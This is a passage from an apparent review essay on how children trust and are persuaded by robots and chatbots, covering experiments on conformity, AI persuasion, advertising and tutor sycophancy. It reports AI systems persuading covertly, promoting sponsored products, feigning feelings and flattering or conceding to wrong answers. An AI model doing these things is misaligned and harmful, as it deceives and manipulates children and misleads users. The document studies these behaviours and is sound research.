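Children usually trust a machine less when they can see it making mistakes, as the word-guessing experiment found. Hoehl and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of children's trust in different informants, which found that four- to six-year-olds consistently gave more weight to accuracy and similar signs of knowledge than to social characteristics, while younger children did not. So a three-year-old may go on believing a friendly machine after a five-year-old has stopped.

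But noticing a mistake doesn't always change what people do. Hoehl and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a robot offered to guide adults out of a building during a staged fire alarm. All of them followed it, though half had just watched the same robot navigate badly. The Swedish students had no chance to learn from the robot's errors because nobody pointed them out.

It is hard to say how familiarity changes these effects, because most studies, including 60 of the 86 in van Straten's review, cover a single meeting. In the longer studies, children's sense of the robot as someone present mostly held steady. Hoehl and colleagues cite one study in which toddlers, after repeated meetings, treated a robot more like another child than like a toy. In another, children aged four to seven who had more experience of robots credited them with more intelligence but fewer human psychological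 traits. So familiarity may make a machine seem less like a friend and more like an expert, at least to children old enough to think about the difference.

### Friends for the young, experts for the old

Hoehl and colleagues see a similar change as children grow up. Young children readily treat a machine as a social being, particularly if it has eyes or talks to them. Older children and adults do so less but rely on machines more for facts. In one experiment, four-year-olds mostly took their questions to a person, while five-year-olds and adults preferred a search engine. In another, seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely than four- and five-year-olds to ask a voice assistant for facts, but they still preferred a human for personal information.

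The age at which children turn to a machine varies between experiments. In a third experiment, seven- and eight-year-olds preferred a teacher to the internet, although adults preferred the internet. A teacher is a stronger alternative than an ordinary person, so the age probably depends on whom else children could ask. Hoehl and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how much of the pattern comes from age and how much from the technology each generation grew up with. Today's four-year-olds may grow up to have different preferences from today's adults.

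If the pattern is real, the same product could mislead younger and older children in different ways. Big eyes and a warm voice would influence a preschooler most, while a confident explanation would have more effect on a teenager. The Swedish students' readiness to abandon correct answers fits this, but the study had no younger children for comparison.

Children still respond socially to robots in adolescence. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of 90 children aged nine, 12 and 15. Each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, which showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into a closet. Robovie said that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of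 the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway, and the children then answered questions for 50 minutes.

| Share of children who agreed | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

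The 15-year-olds were less likely than the 12-year-olds to see Robovie as a friend or a being with feelings, but most still said it could be their friend. They were also less likely than the nine-year-olds to call it intelligent. So in this study, at least, teenagers didn't simply see the robot less as a friend and more as an expert.

Children thought Robovie had some moral claims but not others. Of the 90 children, 54% said that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. Only 14% thought that people shouldn't be able to own Robovie, and a third would have let it vote. When the researchers asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% wouldn't say yes or no, and some placed it in between.

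Robovie had just told the children that it had feelings, so some of them may have been repeating what they had heard. Without a comparison group in which the robot went into the closet quietly, the study by Kahn and colleagues can't show how many children would attribute feelings to a robot that never claimed any.

Believing that a machine has feelings can also stop a child from contradicting it. Robovie complimented each child on their "orange" shoes, which were another colour. All the children remembered the mistake, but 58% hadn't corrected it. Many of those said they had wanted to be polite or had felt awkward, and one didn't want to embarrass a robot they had only just met. As in normative conformity, children who go along with a machine's error in this way know it is wrong, but they do so to spare the machine's feelings rather than to fit in with a group.

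### What a chatbot can reproduce

Most of these features don't need a body. A text chatbot can ask questions, reveal supposed secrets, play the novice or the teacher, sound confident, and be right often enough to earn a child's trust. A voice assistant can add the pauses and changes of pace that made the Swedish robot sound confident or hesitant, and an animated character can add a smile or a frown.

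A modern chatbot probably has an advantage in responsiveness, the feature with the most consistent support. The studies in van Straten's review date from 2017 or earlier, and most needed a hidden person to make the robot respond sensibly. A language model can respond sensibly to any child at any hour without that help.

It is less certain that these features have the same effect on children when the machine has no body, because nearly all of the experiments with children used robots. Van Straten and colleagues cite research in which adults felt more intimate with a chatbot that told them personal things over three conversations. They also cite an older experiment in which people revealed more about themselves to a computer that had first shared information about itself. For children, they mention only an exploratory study of an on-screen robot. Children who told the robot more about themselves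 also felt more connected to it, but the study couldn't show which came first.

A chatbot can't touch a child, be touched, move a toy across the table or look at a bead in the child's hand. When Robovie asked children for a hug, 94% hugged it. A chatbot could still write that it is afraid of the dark or of being deleted, and a child might well feel sorry for it. In the earlier experiment, children showed more empathy for a physical robot than for its on-screen counterpart. This suggests that the chatbot's plea would have less effect than a robot's, but not that it would fail.

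## When should an AI system try to change a child's mind?

A tutor, human or artificial, should correct a child who thinks whales are fish, so restraint can't reasonably mean never changing children's minds. Anyone who argues for restraint has to say which kinds of influence need special justification and why children need more protection than adults.

The argument has four premises:

- Children often shift their judgements towards a machine's.
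- They often don't realise that someone is trying to persuade them.
- Influence that a child can't assess needs a justification that persuading an adult does not.
- One AI system talks to very many children, so a mistake or a hidden motive in it can reach all of them.

If these premises are true, companies shouldn't build systems that persuade children without such a justification. Experiments can't prove the premise about justification, because it is a moral claim, but they can test the other three.

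### Following a machine without checking it

The Plymouth children repeated the robots' wrong answers, but most of the children in the word-guessing game stopped trusting a robot after it had made a few obvious mistakes. Both results fit the claim that children tend to follow a machine when they see no reason to doubt it. That claim is enough for the argument, because a company is unlikely to design a product that draws attention to its own errors.

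Even older students can miss errors in a subject they have studied. On 35 occasions in the experiment by González-Oliveras and colleagues, a Swedish high-school student chose a wrong answer and the robot then argued for it. Each time, the student heard four flawed arguments and kept the wrong answer. Afterwards, the students estimated that the robot had been right 78% of the time, close to the true figure of 75%. They seem to have known roughly how often the robot was wrong without reliably knowing when, although the questionnaire may have hinted that it had made mistakes.

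### From scripted robots to language models

Most of the robots in these experiments had only a few fixed lines. The talking doll didn't argue when a child disagreed about teasing. A language model could ask the child why she disagreed and answer her objection, which might make it more persuasive. It also makes fewer obvious mistakes than a robot that researchers programmed to call a cup a ball, so a child gets fewer signs that it can be wrong. Hoehl and colleagues say it is unclear whether the ways people judge human informants work well for new technological ones. They cite research in which adults rated an AI's competence lower but still followed its advice.

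*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared five language models' replies with people's answers to the same questions on Reddit. The models rarely or never used threats or time pressure, perhaps because developers train them not to. A researcher can script a doll to urge a child to open a forbidden box, but a commercial model might refuse.

At least one effect found with robots also appears in text chat, where the AI has no body. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 adults recruited online in Japan chat with an AI that recommended healthier eating. In some groups, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener. Compared with having no Yuu, people's attitudes shifted more when Yuu was sceptical at first and then persuaded, and less when Yuu stayed unconvinced. Everyone had practised beforehand judging whether an AI was accepting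 persuasion, which probably made Yuu's change of mind obvious.

The robot experiments are useful evidence about which kinds of influence can work on children, but a poor guide to how strongly a language model would influence them.

### How far conversation alone persuades

Recent experiments on persuasion by language models are large, and nearly all tested adults. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 people talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Arguments packed with information persuaded people most, but according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

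*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between the models and people. Newer models did better in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, could choose the issues and prepare in advance. Chatting with a debater raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

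The AI's lead seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. A five-year-old couldn't read a reply that long and wouldn't sit through hearing it. But when the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per reply and made it write at human speed, it still did as well as debaters with extra coaching. An AI toy that gives short replies would lose the advantage of providing more information, but it might still be as persuasive as a very skilled adult.

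*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a much smaller effect when the persuasion was hidden in everyday use. The field experiment gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot, which argued against some users' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, those users' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much.

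All of these experiments relied mainly on text. In the earlier quiz experiment, adults followed an assistant more when it had a human-sounding voice, so the text results may understate how persuasive a talking toy could be. None of these experiments tested children, and there appear to be no experiments that measure how far a chatbot can change a child's opinions. The study of Swedish students comes closest, but the students were nearly adults, and it was a robot that tried to persuade them.

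### Whether children notice persuasion

The best evidence about what children notice comes from advertising. Researchers distinguish selling intent (the advertiser wants you to buy a burger) from persuasive intent (the advertiser wants to change how you feel about the burger so you will buy it). For *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising* (2011), Carter, Patterson and colleagues showed a McDonald's television advertisement to 594 Australian children aged four to 12. Most children understood selling intent by seven or eight, and 90% did by 11 or 12, but only 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds understood persuasive intent.

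Other studies have found even lower figures. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022), a review of 38 articles, includes a study in which 1% of children aged 7 to 9 and 12% of those aged 10 to 12 understood persuasive intent. The age at which children show this understanding varies with the study's method and the advertiser's tactic. According to *Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics* (2011), understanding improves markedly around age 10, but children generally recognise the use of celebrities earlier than they understand product demonstrations.

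Children probably find advertising harder to recognise from a chatbot than on television, where an advertisement interrupts the programme and shows a logo. Packer and colleagues found that children understood television advertising better than games with advertising built into them. A recommendation in the middle of a friendly chat gives even fewer clues. Children may prefer this kind of advertising, however. In *Children's Perspectives of Advertising with Social Robots*, DiPaola, Ostrowski and colleagues (2022) asked 62 children aged nine to 12 to design rules for advertising by robots. The children favoured casual conversation, which they thought would be more pleasant and more relevant to them.

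Understanding an advertisement may not be enough to resist it. Packer and colleagues pooled nine studies and found that advertisements improved young people's attitudes to a product or brand by about 0.4 standard deviations. They concluded that greater understanding didn't protect young people from this effect. That conclusion is a little too firm, since in two of the reviewed studies children who understood persuasion better responded less favourably to the product or brand. *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses* argues that emotional advertising gives children little chance to use what they know, which may be one reason why knowledge often fails to protect them.

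### Why a child's case differs from an adult's

Persuading adults usually needs no special justification, because they can ask who benefits, look for another opinion and walk away. Children often can't do these things, or don't know that they should.

Adults are not very good at detecting persuasion either. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), only 22% of adults noticed any bias in a chatbot that was promoting certain books. If persuasion is wrong because people can't detect it, much persuasion of adults is wrong too.

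That objection is a good reason to protect adults from hidden selling, but children still differ from adults in ways that don't depend on detecting it. Parents and teachers are responsible for what a child learns, and a company that quietly persuades her bypasses them. A child also has fewer settled beliefs to test a new one against. If a machine helps form her values at six, she may later use those values to judge its influence.

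The difference narrows with age. A 16-year-old can weigh most arguments that an adult can, and withholding them would be condescending. But age alone is a poor safeguard, since the Swedish students were about 18 and still gave up correct answers for a robot's wrong ones. Whether an AI system is justified in trying to change a child's mind should depend on whether the child can check the claim, as well as on her age.

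### Small effects and large audiences

WHYY's *How does AI affect child development?* reports that nearly two-thirds of teenagers in a Pew Research Center survey had used an AI chatbot. A system that changed the minds of only 1% of a million children would move 10,000 of them in the same direction. A biased teacher affects one class at a time, and the pupils will have other teachers with other biases.

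Reaching many children also has advantages. A regulator can test one chatbot before release more easily than it can observe thousands of teachers, and a chatbot can spread a good explanation of fractions as widely as a confusing one. The size of the audience is therefore a stronger reason to test chatbots carefully than to keep them from trying to change children's minds.

The field experiment found little effect from hidden persuasion, but it may understate what an AI toy could do. Its chatbot had to wait for a suitable opening, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A toy can raise a subject itself. Velez and colleagues also paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or secretly favourable to social media. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of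 0.10 remained three weeks later. If a school told pupils to research a topic with a slanted chatbot, this result would be a better guide to the effect than the field experiment's 0.034, though the participants were still adults.

### Reasons, recommendations and pressure

Restraint on persuasion need not rule out teaching, because good teaching mostly works by giving reasons, and this kind of influence needs the least justification. A tutor who explains that whales are mammals because they breathe air and feed their young on milk gives a child reasons she can check in a book and use to decide whether dolphins are mammals too.

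A machine's reasons can still be wrong, as the Swedish robot's were. One of the researchers quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out that even accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out. So a machine that argues with a child should also make its claims easy to check and say when it isn't sure. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that children can't tell whether a chatbot has made something up if it doesn't explain itself, but can verify an answer when it cites a source.

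A recommendation requires more trust. If a chatbot tells a boy which book about volcanoes is best for him, he has to rely on its judgement. That is harmless when the advice is sound, nobody has paid for it, and he can freely ignore it. A recommendation needs more justification when the choice is expensive or hard to reverse.

Emotional pressure can succeed whether or not the suggestion is any good. The necklace robot's sad face made children replace nearly every bead, though there was nothing wrong with the beads. It's less clear that an emotional style persuades people in text. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested 360 people online and found that a chatbot's personality changed how they felt but not their donation decisions. Even if the effect on children proved equally weak, a machine that tells a child it will be lonely without her pressures her to feel responsible for it, and she gains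 nothing from that. Warmth and encouragement are different, provided the machine doesn't withdraw them when she says no.

Selling adds a conflict of interest, since the company gains when the child or, more often, her parents pay. Even honest reasons to buy become suspect, because the company chooses which ones the machine mentions.

Informed adults disagree about some moral and political questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat or which party should govern, and a company has no special authority to settle them for other people's children. A chatbot can explain the main positions and the reasons for them, but it shouldn't try to persuade the child of one, even if its developers are sure they are right.

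Silence also influences children. If a boy asks whether racism is wrong and the chatbot changes the subject, he may conclude that the answer is unclear. Even a plain factual answer may not be neutral. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes a study in which a chatbot's summaries of historical events affected readers' opinions of those events. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from models that nobody had asked to persuade. They counted ordinary techniques such as logical argument, and their users were simulated, so the figure doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But because these techniques are so common, a rule against all influence would be unworkable. The rule has to restrict what a developer tries to achieve and the methods the system uses.

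### A toy that urges a child to brush her teeth

Machines can help children look after their health. University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions* mentions a programme in which social robots helped diabetic children to accept their condition. Encouraging tooth-brushing is even easier to justify, because parents want it and nobody seriously disputes that it is good for the child.

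A toy bear may remind a girl to brush her teeth, explain that brushing protects them from cavities, and sing for two minutes while she does it. She might not understand that the bear is trying to change her habits, but her parents' knowledge partly makes up for that, since they can switch it off.

A robot bear that encourages a child to brush her teeth shouldn't say that it will cry if she goes to bed without brushing. It can use a song or a reminder without making her feel guilty, and a child who learns to brush to spare the bear's feelings may do other things for the same reason. These concerns apply even if, as a parent might argue, clean teeth matter more than a moment of guilt. If the bear promotes one brand of toothpaste, it is advertising to her.

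The experiment with Yuu suggests that the bear could also act as a fellow learner. It could pretend to brush its own teeth alongside the child, a game that most children understand. It would be worse for a chatbot to tell a ten-year-old that it used to hate brushing until it tried a new routine. She might take this as real experience, and therefore as evidence that the routine works, even though the company made it up.

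### A tutor that recommends a paid extra

Suppose an AI maths tutor on a tablet tells a nine-year-old boy that he would find fractions easier with the premium version. He has just spent half an hour accepting its corrections, so he has good reason to believe it. He may well know that companies want to sell things, but he is less likely to realise that the tutor's advice is meant to change what he wants.

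The shopping experiment shows how strong this kind of recommendation can be. Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 adults choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. They secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, scoring anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

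| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

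Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade people. When it did, the label and warning reduced its success rate by less than six percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and parents usually control a nine-year-old's spending. But he can still keep asking them for the upgrade, and he will believe he needs it.

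Labels help teenagers recognise advertising. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy* (2026), Lin, Chang and colleagues showed 3,149 Taiwanese students aged 15 to 18 a social media post for alcohol-free beer. When the post began by naming its sponsor and ended with advertising hashtags, 80% recognised it as an advertisement, compared with 65% when it had no disclosure. One in five still missed it, and these students were much older than the boy with the tablet.

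A label is therefore too weak a safeguard, and the tutor shouldn't recommend the upgrade to the boy at all. If his results suggest that extra practice would help, the company can tell his parents outside the lesson, show them the results and mention free alternatives. Parents can be persuaded too, but they can compare prices, and the money is theirs. The company also mustn't make the free lessons worse to create a need for the upgrade.

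### A chatbot that a child asks about teasing

Here the child has asked for an opinion on a moral question, but one that is less contested than eating meat. Few people would defend teasing that hurts someone. The chatbot should say that such teasing isn't all right and explain that the other child may feel humiliated or left out. It can add that friends sometimes tease each other and both enjoy it, and suggest ways to tell the difference, for instance by noticing whether the other child is laughing too.

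This answer would rarely need to change the child's mind. In the experiment with the talking doll, children said at first that the behaviour in the videos was "not OK" in 86% of cases. They may lack a good explanation of why. An explanation also gives the child some protection against being persuaded by another machine, because a girl who knows why teasing hurts can answer a doll that says teasing is OK.

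The answers to the doll's questions about conventions depend on the setting. If a child asks whether she may wear a costume to daycare, a chatbot that doesn't know the daycare's rules should tell her to ask there. If she asks whether a school should expel bullies, the chatbot should explain the main arguments without campaigning for one side, because reasonable adults disagree.

### Restraints that don't depend on a body

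The same judgements apply if a voice on a phone replaces the bear or a text box replaces the tutor. Text alone can change adults' views considerably, and if a rule covered only robots, a company could easily avoid it by moving the same script to an app.

Whatever form the system takes, it shouldn't try to sell to a child in conversation, invent experiences or feelings to win her agreement, sound surer than the evidence allows, or recruit her to one side of a contested question. It should be free to correct her factual mistakes, explain its reasons and encourage habits that her parents know about and accept. For parents to know, companies have to tell them plainly what a product encourages. In the field experiment, someone reading over a user's shoulder would have seen no sign of the hidden instructions until the subject came up.

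SRCD (2026), a society of researchers in child development, recommends keeping AI "task-bound". This would limit opportunities for persuasion, because a spelling tutor that sticks to spelling has little reason to discuss elections or toothpaste. It would limit them less for an AI whose task is to keep a child company.

Robots may need more testing than screen-based AI because they can add touch, gaze and a drooping head to the same words. Before using these features to encourage a habit, a company should find out whether children still feel free to refuse.

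## How should an AI system respond when a child is wrong or wants approval?

A chatbot that isn't designed to persuade children can still mislead a child by agreeing with her when she is wrong. This is an example of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It is the reverse of a child conforming to a machine, because the machine repeats the child's wrong answer.

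A child can be wrong and want approval at the same time. Suppose a boy who half believes that whales are fish asks a chatbot, "Whales are fish, right?" If the chatbot agrees, he may think a better-informed source has confirmed his guess, when it has only repeated it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) warns that students may defer to an AI's feedback without recognising that it depends on their own earlier answers. Adults can make the same mistake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people often called a sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" even when it merely echoed them.

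### How often language models give way

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, put 14,042 multiple-choice questions to five OpenAI models, sometimes adding a student's guess. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 nano, got 68% right without a guess. A wrong guess lowered its accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a right one raised it by about as much. Such a tutor would help stronger students more than weaker ones, who need more help. But no students took part, and the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their working.

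Newer models rarely give in to users who are wrong about plain facts. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations where a scripted user pushed a wrong answer three times. By the end, the models had adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles that took many clues to check.

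Most of the concessions on these puzzles came from models that couldn't solve them. Models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, compared with 3.5% about puzzles they could. Yang and colleagues compare this to the difference between informational and normative conformity in people. Two of the models were also tested at maximum reasoning effort, and neither conceded on any puzzle.

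Results look worse in tutoring. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct simulated students' misconceptions in six school subjects. The students then pressed the models to agree, for example by saying their notes supported them. The models gave way in 14.1% of 4,529 replies.

That figure depends heavily on how far a reply can soften a correction before it counts as sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci counted replies that endorsed a misconception or substantially blurred it, while Yang's figure covers only replies that adopted the wrong answer outright. Kasneci and Kasneci used the same two models as judges, and GPT-5.2 rated none of its own replies as sycophantic. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves, almost always in favour of the stricter judge. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed,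 and found ten of them sycophantic. If that sample is typical, the rate by their own standard is above 20%.

### Tests that pose as children

In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI posing as a child of 10 to 12 or a teenager of 13 to 17 held 1,144 conversations with 11 apps. Another AI graded 47% of the conversations as failures. Whether an app flattered the child predicted its overall safety better than any other behaviour KORA examined, although 11 apps is a very small sample for that comparison.

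Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that, in the same project, telling each model it was talking to a child of a certain age raised safety scores by an average of 26 points. This is encouraging because it shows that the models could already respond more safely to children, although they didn't do so by default.

KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk like a real one. These tests also can't show how too much agreement affects a child. No experiments appear to measure how a sycophantic chatbot changes children's beliefs or behaviour.

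### Whether children notice the mistake

Sycophancy would matter less if children could spot it. *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Ramanan and colleagues, 2025) studied how 21 children aged six to 11 found and explained the errors an AI had made on visual puzzles. The study used pictures because mistakes in text are harder to detect, and spotting them often requires knowledge of the subject. An AI's authoritative tone can also make a wrong answer look right.

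*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* likewise reports that prior knowledge helps children judge a chatbot. But children mostly ask about things they don't know. Some middle-school students in the study deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because they worked as intended. So a child who says she trusts a chatbot may not mean that she believes what it says.

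Warnings that AI can make mistakes probably help older children more than younger ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) reports that, in the studies it covers, only children past the preoperational stage, which ends at about age seven, showed that disclaimers had made them aware of chatbots' limits. Such a warning is therefore a poor safeguard for a five-year-old. None of this work appears to test whether children notice when a chatbot has changed its answer to match theirs.

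### Encouragement and flattery

A chatbot can also flatter a child without getting any fact wrong, for instance by calling an ordinary story amazing. Children need encouragement, so the chatbot should still praise them.

The effect of praise seems to depend on what is praised. *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (2025) cites research in which praise for working hard was more effective than praise for being smart or getting full marks. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) cites evidence that praise can reduce students' motivation and their confidence in their own ability, mainly when teachers praise traits rather than effort. One likely reason is that a child who has been told she is smart may no longer seem smart if she struggles with the next problem.

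Inflating praise can also remove its benefit. In the virtual-reality experiment in *Parental praise and children's exploration*, children with lower self-esteem explored more after modest praise than after none, but inflated praise had no such effect. Modest praise made children with higher self-esteem explore less, so it doesn't suit every child.

Children may also read inflated praise as a sign of low ability. In *You did incredibly well!*, 79% of children thought a student who received inflated praise was less smart than one who received modest praise. The children were judging other students, and the praise came from a teacher. A child might instead discount a chatbot's praise, particularly if the chatbot praises everything.

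Praise can also replace help. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that language models gave more praise and less constructive criticism for the same essays when the prompt identified the student as, for example, Black, female or learning-disabled. The writing tool in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) avoids empty praise by tying each compliment to something specific, such as a sentence that sums up a paragraph well, and by offering slightly more suggestions than compliments. This is a good approach to children's writing too, though a six-year-old may need fewer suggestions.

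### When a machine should change its answer

A machine that never changed its answer would avoid sycophancy, but it would also put more pressure on a child who is right. Children don't always challenge a machine's mistakes. Most of those who met Robovie, for example, didn't correct its mistaken remark about their orange shoes.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both sides of this problem in small language models. After each answer, a simulated user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Suppose that a share *a* of the first answers are right, that the model abandons a share *k* of those, and that it corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones. The challenge then changes its accuracy by:

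(1 − a) × c − a × k

One model, Qwen3-4B, initially got 66 of every 100 questions right. When challenged and given room for a long reply, it abandoned about nine of its right answers (13.6%) and corrected about 15 of its wrong ones (43.2%), which raised its score by nearly six points. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (well under 100 words), the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and the gain disappeared. Toys and voice assistants usually give short replies, so they may need to reason through a challenge silently before they speak.

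Setting the formula to zero shows that a challenge helps only if *a* is below c / (c + k), which is 76% for this model with long replies. An AI that gets nearly every times-table question right has almost no errors to correct, so changing an answer under pressure would nearly always make it wrong. On a harder question, the AI should recheck its work and change the answer only if it finds a mistake.

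Making a model less likely to change its answers isn't a good substitute for checking whether they are right. In a test where Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, Lee adjusted the model's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning right answers, but it also nearly stopped correcting wrong ones.

A tutor can also be sycophantic by agreeing with a child's doubts. *Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tested eleven models on simulated school maths conversations. When students doubted their own correct reasoning, the models often diagnosed a misconception that wasn't there. An anxious child whose work is correct may need a tutor that disagrees with her doubts.

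### An eight-year-old who insists that 7 × 8 is 54

If a girl practising her times tables with an AI tutor types that 7 × 8 is 54, the tutor shouldn't reply "Well done". *Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025) records AI tutors making this kind of mistake, in one case after a student answered "thirty" instead of 36.

*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) recommends that a tutor identify the mistake and address the misunderstanding behind it without giving away the answer. So the tutor might tell her that 54 isn't quite right and ask how she worked it out. She may have been thinking of 6 × 9, which is 54, but her answer alone doesn't show that.

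She replies, "It is 54. My teacher said so." An eight-year-old is more likely to mention her teacher than to offer a proof. In the Princeton thesis, appeals to authority were especially likely to make language models switch to the student's wrong answer, while arguments did the least harm.

The tutor should keep its answer, but it doesn't have to call the teacher wrong, since the girl may have misheard. It can show her the multiples of eight: 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56. The seventh number is 56, and 54 isn't on the list. She can check this with counters or her fingers, so she doesn't have to choose between trusting the tutor and trusting her memory.

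Developers often tell AI tutors to give hints instead of answers. But *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes the evidence so far for tutors based on language models as discouraging, so there is little reason to keep giving hints once a child is stuck.

The tutor shouldn't soften the correction with "I might be wrong", because there is no real doubt about 7 × 8. If it hedges anyway, the girl will learn to ignore the phrase when it matters. It should save those words for questions it may well get wrong, such as a puzzle with many clues or a blurry photo of her homework. People respond to how sure a machine sounds, as the Swedish students did, so its tone should match its accuracy.

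She may then write, "Please don't tell me I'm wrong." In the tutoring test, GPT-5.2 gave way to this sort of plea 18.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 8.9%. One could defend giving way, because blunt correction can make a child give up. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that tutors should be tactful, and object only when tact leaves the misconception in place. The tutor can say that many people make this mistake and suggest an easier problem, as long as it doesn't say that 54 is right.

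The tutor also doesn't need to make her agree. Repeating "56" a fourth time would pressure her without giving her a reason, so the tutor should suggest that she ask her teacher tomorrow, then move on. If she does count up to 56, the tutor can praise her for counting all seven eights without missing one rather than call her a maths genius, because the specific praise is true and tells her what to do next time.

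### A child who wants approval for excluding a classmate

Suppose a ten-year-old boy tells a chatbot that he and his friends wouldn't let Sam join their football game because Sam is annoying, then asks, "That's fine, isn't it?" He can't settle this by counting, and models are much more likely to give people the approval they want when there is nothing to check. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, models ended up endorsing the user's preferred personal choice in 77% of conversations.

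Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

How the boy phrases his question may make a large difference to the answer he gets. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models to judge short moral stories, then pushed back in different ways. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without pushback. A mild challenge that stated no opinion raised the rate by only about five points. Stated opinions didn't sway Claude Opus 5. A company that tests its chatbot only with "Are you sure?" could therefore miss any tendency to give in to a stated opinion, such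 as the one in the boy's question.

Approval can affect what people do next. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 adults, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who received sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. In a three-week experiment, people who used sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*).

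The participants in Cheng's experiments had an average age of 38, so we don't know how large the effect would be in children. A ten-year-old has less experience of repairing friendships than an adult, which could make bad advice more harmful. But he will see Sam at school tomorrow, and he may learn more from Sam's reaction than from the chatbot.

Children seem willing to ask machines about other people. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which children aged six and eight could ask either a parent or ChatGPT's voice each question. For questions about understanding other people, they chose ChatGPT more often. Perhaps ChatGPT was the more exciting choice, since they can ask their parents any day.

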